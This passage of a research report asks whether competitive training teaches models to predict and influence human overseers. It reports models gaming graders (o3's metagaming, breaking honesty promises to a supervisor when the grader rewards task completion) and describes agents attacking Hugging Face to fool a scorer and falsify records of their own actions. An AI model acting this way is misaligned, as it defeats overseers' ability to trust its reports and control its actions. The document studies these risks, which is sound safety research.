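The table shows how to interpret the main patterns of results.

| Competitive copy compared with the control | Most likely explanation | Bearing on a transferable model of overseers |
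|---|---|---|
| No better with any partner | Both learned only the game | Against |
| Better with artificial partners only | It learned how artificial partners behave | Against |
| Higher payoffs with people, but no better forecasts | It plays better, or people adapted to it | Weak support |
| Better forecasts of human opponents, but not of overseers | It learned about players of the game | Against transfer between roles |
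| Better forecasts of overseers, but no change in behaviour | It doesn't use what it can predict | Supports prediction, not influence |
| Equal gains with human overseers and equally restricted model overseers | It learned how limited overseers in general behave | Supports it, but not specific to people |
| Larger gains with human overseers, and all five results above | It learned something about how people oversee | Strong support |
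| Worse forecasts of people than before training, while the control's are unchanged | Competitive training damaged its inherited human model | Against |

A result near zero counts against transfer only if the study was precise enough. If $N_H$ is 0 with a standard error of 3 points, the 95% interval runs from about −6 to +6, so the true gain could be as large as the one in the invented example.

### Do models treat people and AI systems differently?

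No published study appears to have run this comparison, but several are relevant to parts of it. In *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, Kim (2025) asked 28 language models to play a game in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100, and the player closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If all the players reason perfectly and expect one another to, they all choose 0. Kim told the models their opponents were humans, other AI models or AI models like themselves, and asked each model for a number 50 times per condition.

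In 21 of the 28 models, the guess clearly depended on how the opponents were described. Their median guess was 20 against humans and 0 against AI models. Kim interprets this as self-awareness, but knowledge of a famous game would explain the difference just as well. According to Kim, people's guesses are typically around 22 to 33. Two-thirds of that is about 15 to 22, so 20 is a sensible reply.

A guess of 0 was a worse reply to other AI models, since the winning number in a contest among all 28 would have been roughly 5 or 6, going by the guesses Kim reports. The models seem to have applied a stereotype of AI systems as perfectly rational. They never played against anyone, so the experiment can't show whether they would have corrected it. Kim also tested only finished models, so we can't tell which stage of training produced the difference.

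Models can even treat artificial partners differently depending on how the partners are described. In *The AI in the Mirror*, Long and Teplica (2025) had four models play a repeated game in which players decide how much to contribute to a common pool. Telling a model that it was playing against itself, instead of "another AI agent", significantly changed how much it cooperated.

Researchers could separate the effect of the description from that of the partner by describing half of the human partners to the model as AI systems and half of the AI partners as people. If the competitive copy's advantage depended on the description, the copy would have learned what to expect from the word "human". If the advantage depended on the actual partner, the copy would have learned to respond to how people behave.

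People also act differently when they know they are dealing with a machine. *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025) reports that more people chose 0 against language models than against other people in an experiment with the same kind of number game. A model that always answers 20 against humans may therefore guess too high if they know it is a model.

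The effect of telling people that a partner is artificial varies. *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026) reviews evidence that people often cooperate less with a partner they know to be artificial. But in *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), labelling one group member as an AI made no detectable difference. Players saw only anonymous group totals, so they had little reason to treat that member differently. The simplest solution is to tell all participants that they are dealing with an AI, since overseers normally know that they are reviewing an AI system's work.

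In live interaction, models may miss what people are trying to do. *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026) compared pairs of people, pairs of AI systems and mixed pairs on a task in which partners repeatedly described things to each other. In mixed pairs, people often proposed conventions that the AI partner didn't adopt. Overseers do something similar when they explain a problem once and then call it "the usual problem", so a test could measure how quickly each copy learns such shorthand from a new reviewer.

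### Other people's beliefs inside a model

Researchers can also look for knowledge of others in a model's internal activity. They usually train a probe, a simple classifier that tries to read a particular fact from that activity. If $h$ is a list of numbers describing the activity, a linear probe estimates the probability that the fact is true as

$$P(y=1\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+c)}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $c$.

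*Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) applied probes to two small models as they processed false-belief stories, one for the main character's belief and another for what an all-knowing reader would believe. Both probes found usable information, but the models' activity was biased towards the reader's view. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) found that many parts of a video-and-text model also carried information about a character's beliefs.

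*Agentic Large Language Models* describes research suggesting that these internal representations become more reliable in larger models and after instruction tuning. The same research found that the representation of the reader's belief is fairly stable, but the representation of the character's belief changes with irrelevant details of the prompt. The models' unreliable answers to altered stories may therefore come from unstable representations of what other people believe.

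The same method would suit cases where the overseer hasn't seen something the system has, such as a failed check in the log. Researchers could test whether a probe distinguishes the overseer's view from the system's own more accurately in the competitive copy than in the control. They would then need to alter the activity the probe reads and see whether the system's behaviour changes, because a probe can detect information that a model never uses. An unchanged probe score wouldn't rule out an effect of training, because in Nagar and Tan's study of tic-tac-toe, play improved without any detectable increase in strategic information.

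### What models learn about graders

The most direct evidence about overseers concerns automated ones. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), a post on OpenAI's research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined versions of the o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training. They define "metagaming" as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the task's scenario. Metagaming increased during training in tests of both safety and engineering ability. On the safety tests, the share of responses in which the model suggested it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training had included no safety tests. In at least one test, metagaming increased while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain the increase there.

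This affects the controlled comparison, because a model can start reasoning about oversight without practising against an opponent. The control might do so too if its training uses rewards. That would raise both $H_S$ and $H_C$ and would not show up in $N_H$, so researchers should also report the control's own gain, $H_S-H_0$. A model can also talk about oversight without understanding it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya count reasoning as metagaming even when the model is wrong about how the oversight works.

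Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, tested whether beliefs about a grader affect what a model does. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on invented documents such as news articles and company memos. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain behaviour and another authority preferred the opposite. In the other copy's documents, the preferences were reversed. If $R_1$ and $R_2$ are how often the two copies show the behaviour, the effect is

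$$\Delta=\log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive $\Delta$ means that the model sides with the grader. Log-odds keep the measure usable when the behaviour is already very common or very rare.

In one test, the model had to choose between keeping a promise of honesty to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a task. A late version of o3 from the same training run broke the promise 87% of the time after learning from documents that the grader rewarded completing tasks, and 9% of the time after learning that the grader rewarded honesty. An early version broke it 40% and 24% of the time. The difference in log-odds between the two conditions was 0.7 for the early version and 4.2 for the late one.

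The researchers also compared authorities in pairs, using neutral choices of coding style. The authorities were the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and, as a control, fictional EU laws. Suppose that learning an authority's preference shifts the log-odds by a weight $w$ in the direction it prefers. For authorities $i$ and $j$, the measured effect is then

$$\Delta_{ij}=2(w_i-w_j)$$

During training, the effect grew in pairs that included the grader and changed less in the others. If the weights for users and leadership had also risen, the model should have sided with them more against the EU laws. So the training seems to have made o3 more responsive to beliefs about an automated grader, without a similar change for the human authorities. This evidence comes from one training run on one kind of task, and the training was not specifically competitive.

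An earlier version of the method failed because it told models what only one authority preferred, and they assumed that other authorities would agree. A test of whether a model tracks its human reviewers should therefore give the reviewers and an automated grader opposite preferences. Researchers could fine-tune the competitive copy and the control on these preferences and compare how far each follows the reviewers. Fine-tuning avoids stating the preferences in the prompt, where capable models may recognise them as part of a test.

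Models may also track graders without mentioning them. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally represents environments where cheating is easier differently from those where it is harder. This distinction grew during training, along with unstated reasoning about graders. Steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward. The steering result is closer to the evidence we would want for human overseers than a probe result alone, because it shows that the representation affects behaviour.

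### Why the Hugging Face attack concerns a scorer

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines the agents' messages and reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group.

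The agents were taking a test of hacking skill, and many had tasks that were impossible to complete as intended. They looked for ways to make the automated scorer pass them anyway. An AI classifier judged that 97 of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour were seeking information about the scorer or access to it. Many of the agents also aimed to alter the records of their own actions. In every such case the investigators saw, the agent's stated purpose was to fool the scorer, not a person. The investigators found only rare and weak reasoning about avoiding detection by people.

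The agents looked for the kind of knowledge that describes a program, namely its source code, the command that ran it and the evidence it checked. Someone who has a program's code can work out exactly how it will respond, as GPT-5.4 nearly always could when Xie and colleagues gave it the opponents' rules. A human reviewer has no such code to find, and their attention and judgement may vary from one case to the next.

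After reading a paper about the test, the agents also wrongly concluded that the scorer would examine their records for signs of cheating. Wijk and colleagues understand that OpenAI used no such scorer, so the agents could have passed without altering anything. The incident is therefore good evidence that the agents were interested in the scorer, but not that they modeled it accurately.

The agents may still have been able to reason about people. One considered emailing a dataset's owner to ask for access, and another objected that this would be social engineering. A false record made to deceive a scorer could also deceive a human investigator, so an agent can undermine human oversight without modelling the people involved.

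The investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the records, although other copies of it had taken part in the attack. They warn that they may have missed stronger examples of deception. The incident also lacks a comparison with a differently trained model, so it can't show whether practice with other agents caused the behaviour.

### Limits on testing exploitation of people

A full test of influence would have to let a model try to get bad work past people, which limits what researchers can ethically do. Forecasting doesn't require misleading anyone, so researchers should begin by having the models forecast recorded decisions from reviewers who have agreed to this use. If the competitive copy forecasts these decisions no better than the control, there is much less reason to run a riskier live test.

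In a live test, approving bad work should have no consequences outside the study, and participants should not lose pay for being fooled. Some earlier studies withheld information that an overseer would normally have. For example, most players in the games used in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* didn't know that their opponent was a language model, and those in the matrix games found out for certain only afterwards. Researchers testing overseers don't need to hide this.

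Researchers should also warn participants that some of the work contains deliberate mistakes, and afterwards show them which work did. The warning will probably make people more careful than they are in their jobs, so the test may understate how often a model could mislead them. The warning won't bias the comparison in favour of either copy, but if participants become so careful that they catch nearly everything, the test won't detect a difference between them.

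It would be wrong for these studies to let a model look for participants who are lonely, exhausted or short of money and exploit this to get their approval, or to have it build someone's trust over months in order to abuse it. We can't learn how well a model would do these things from short sessions with well-protected volunteers.
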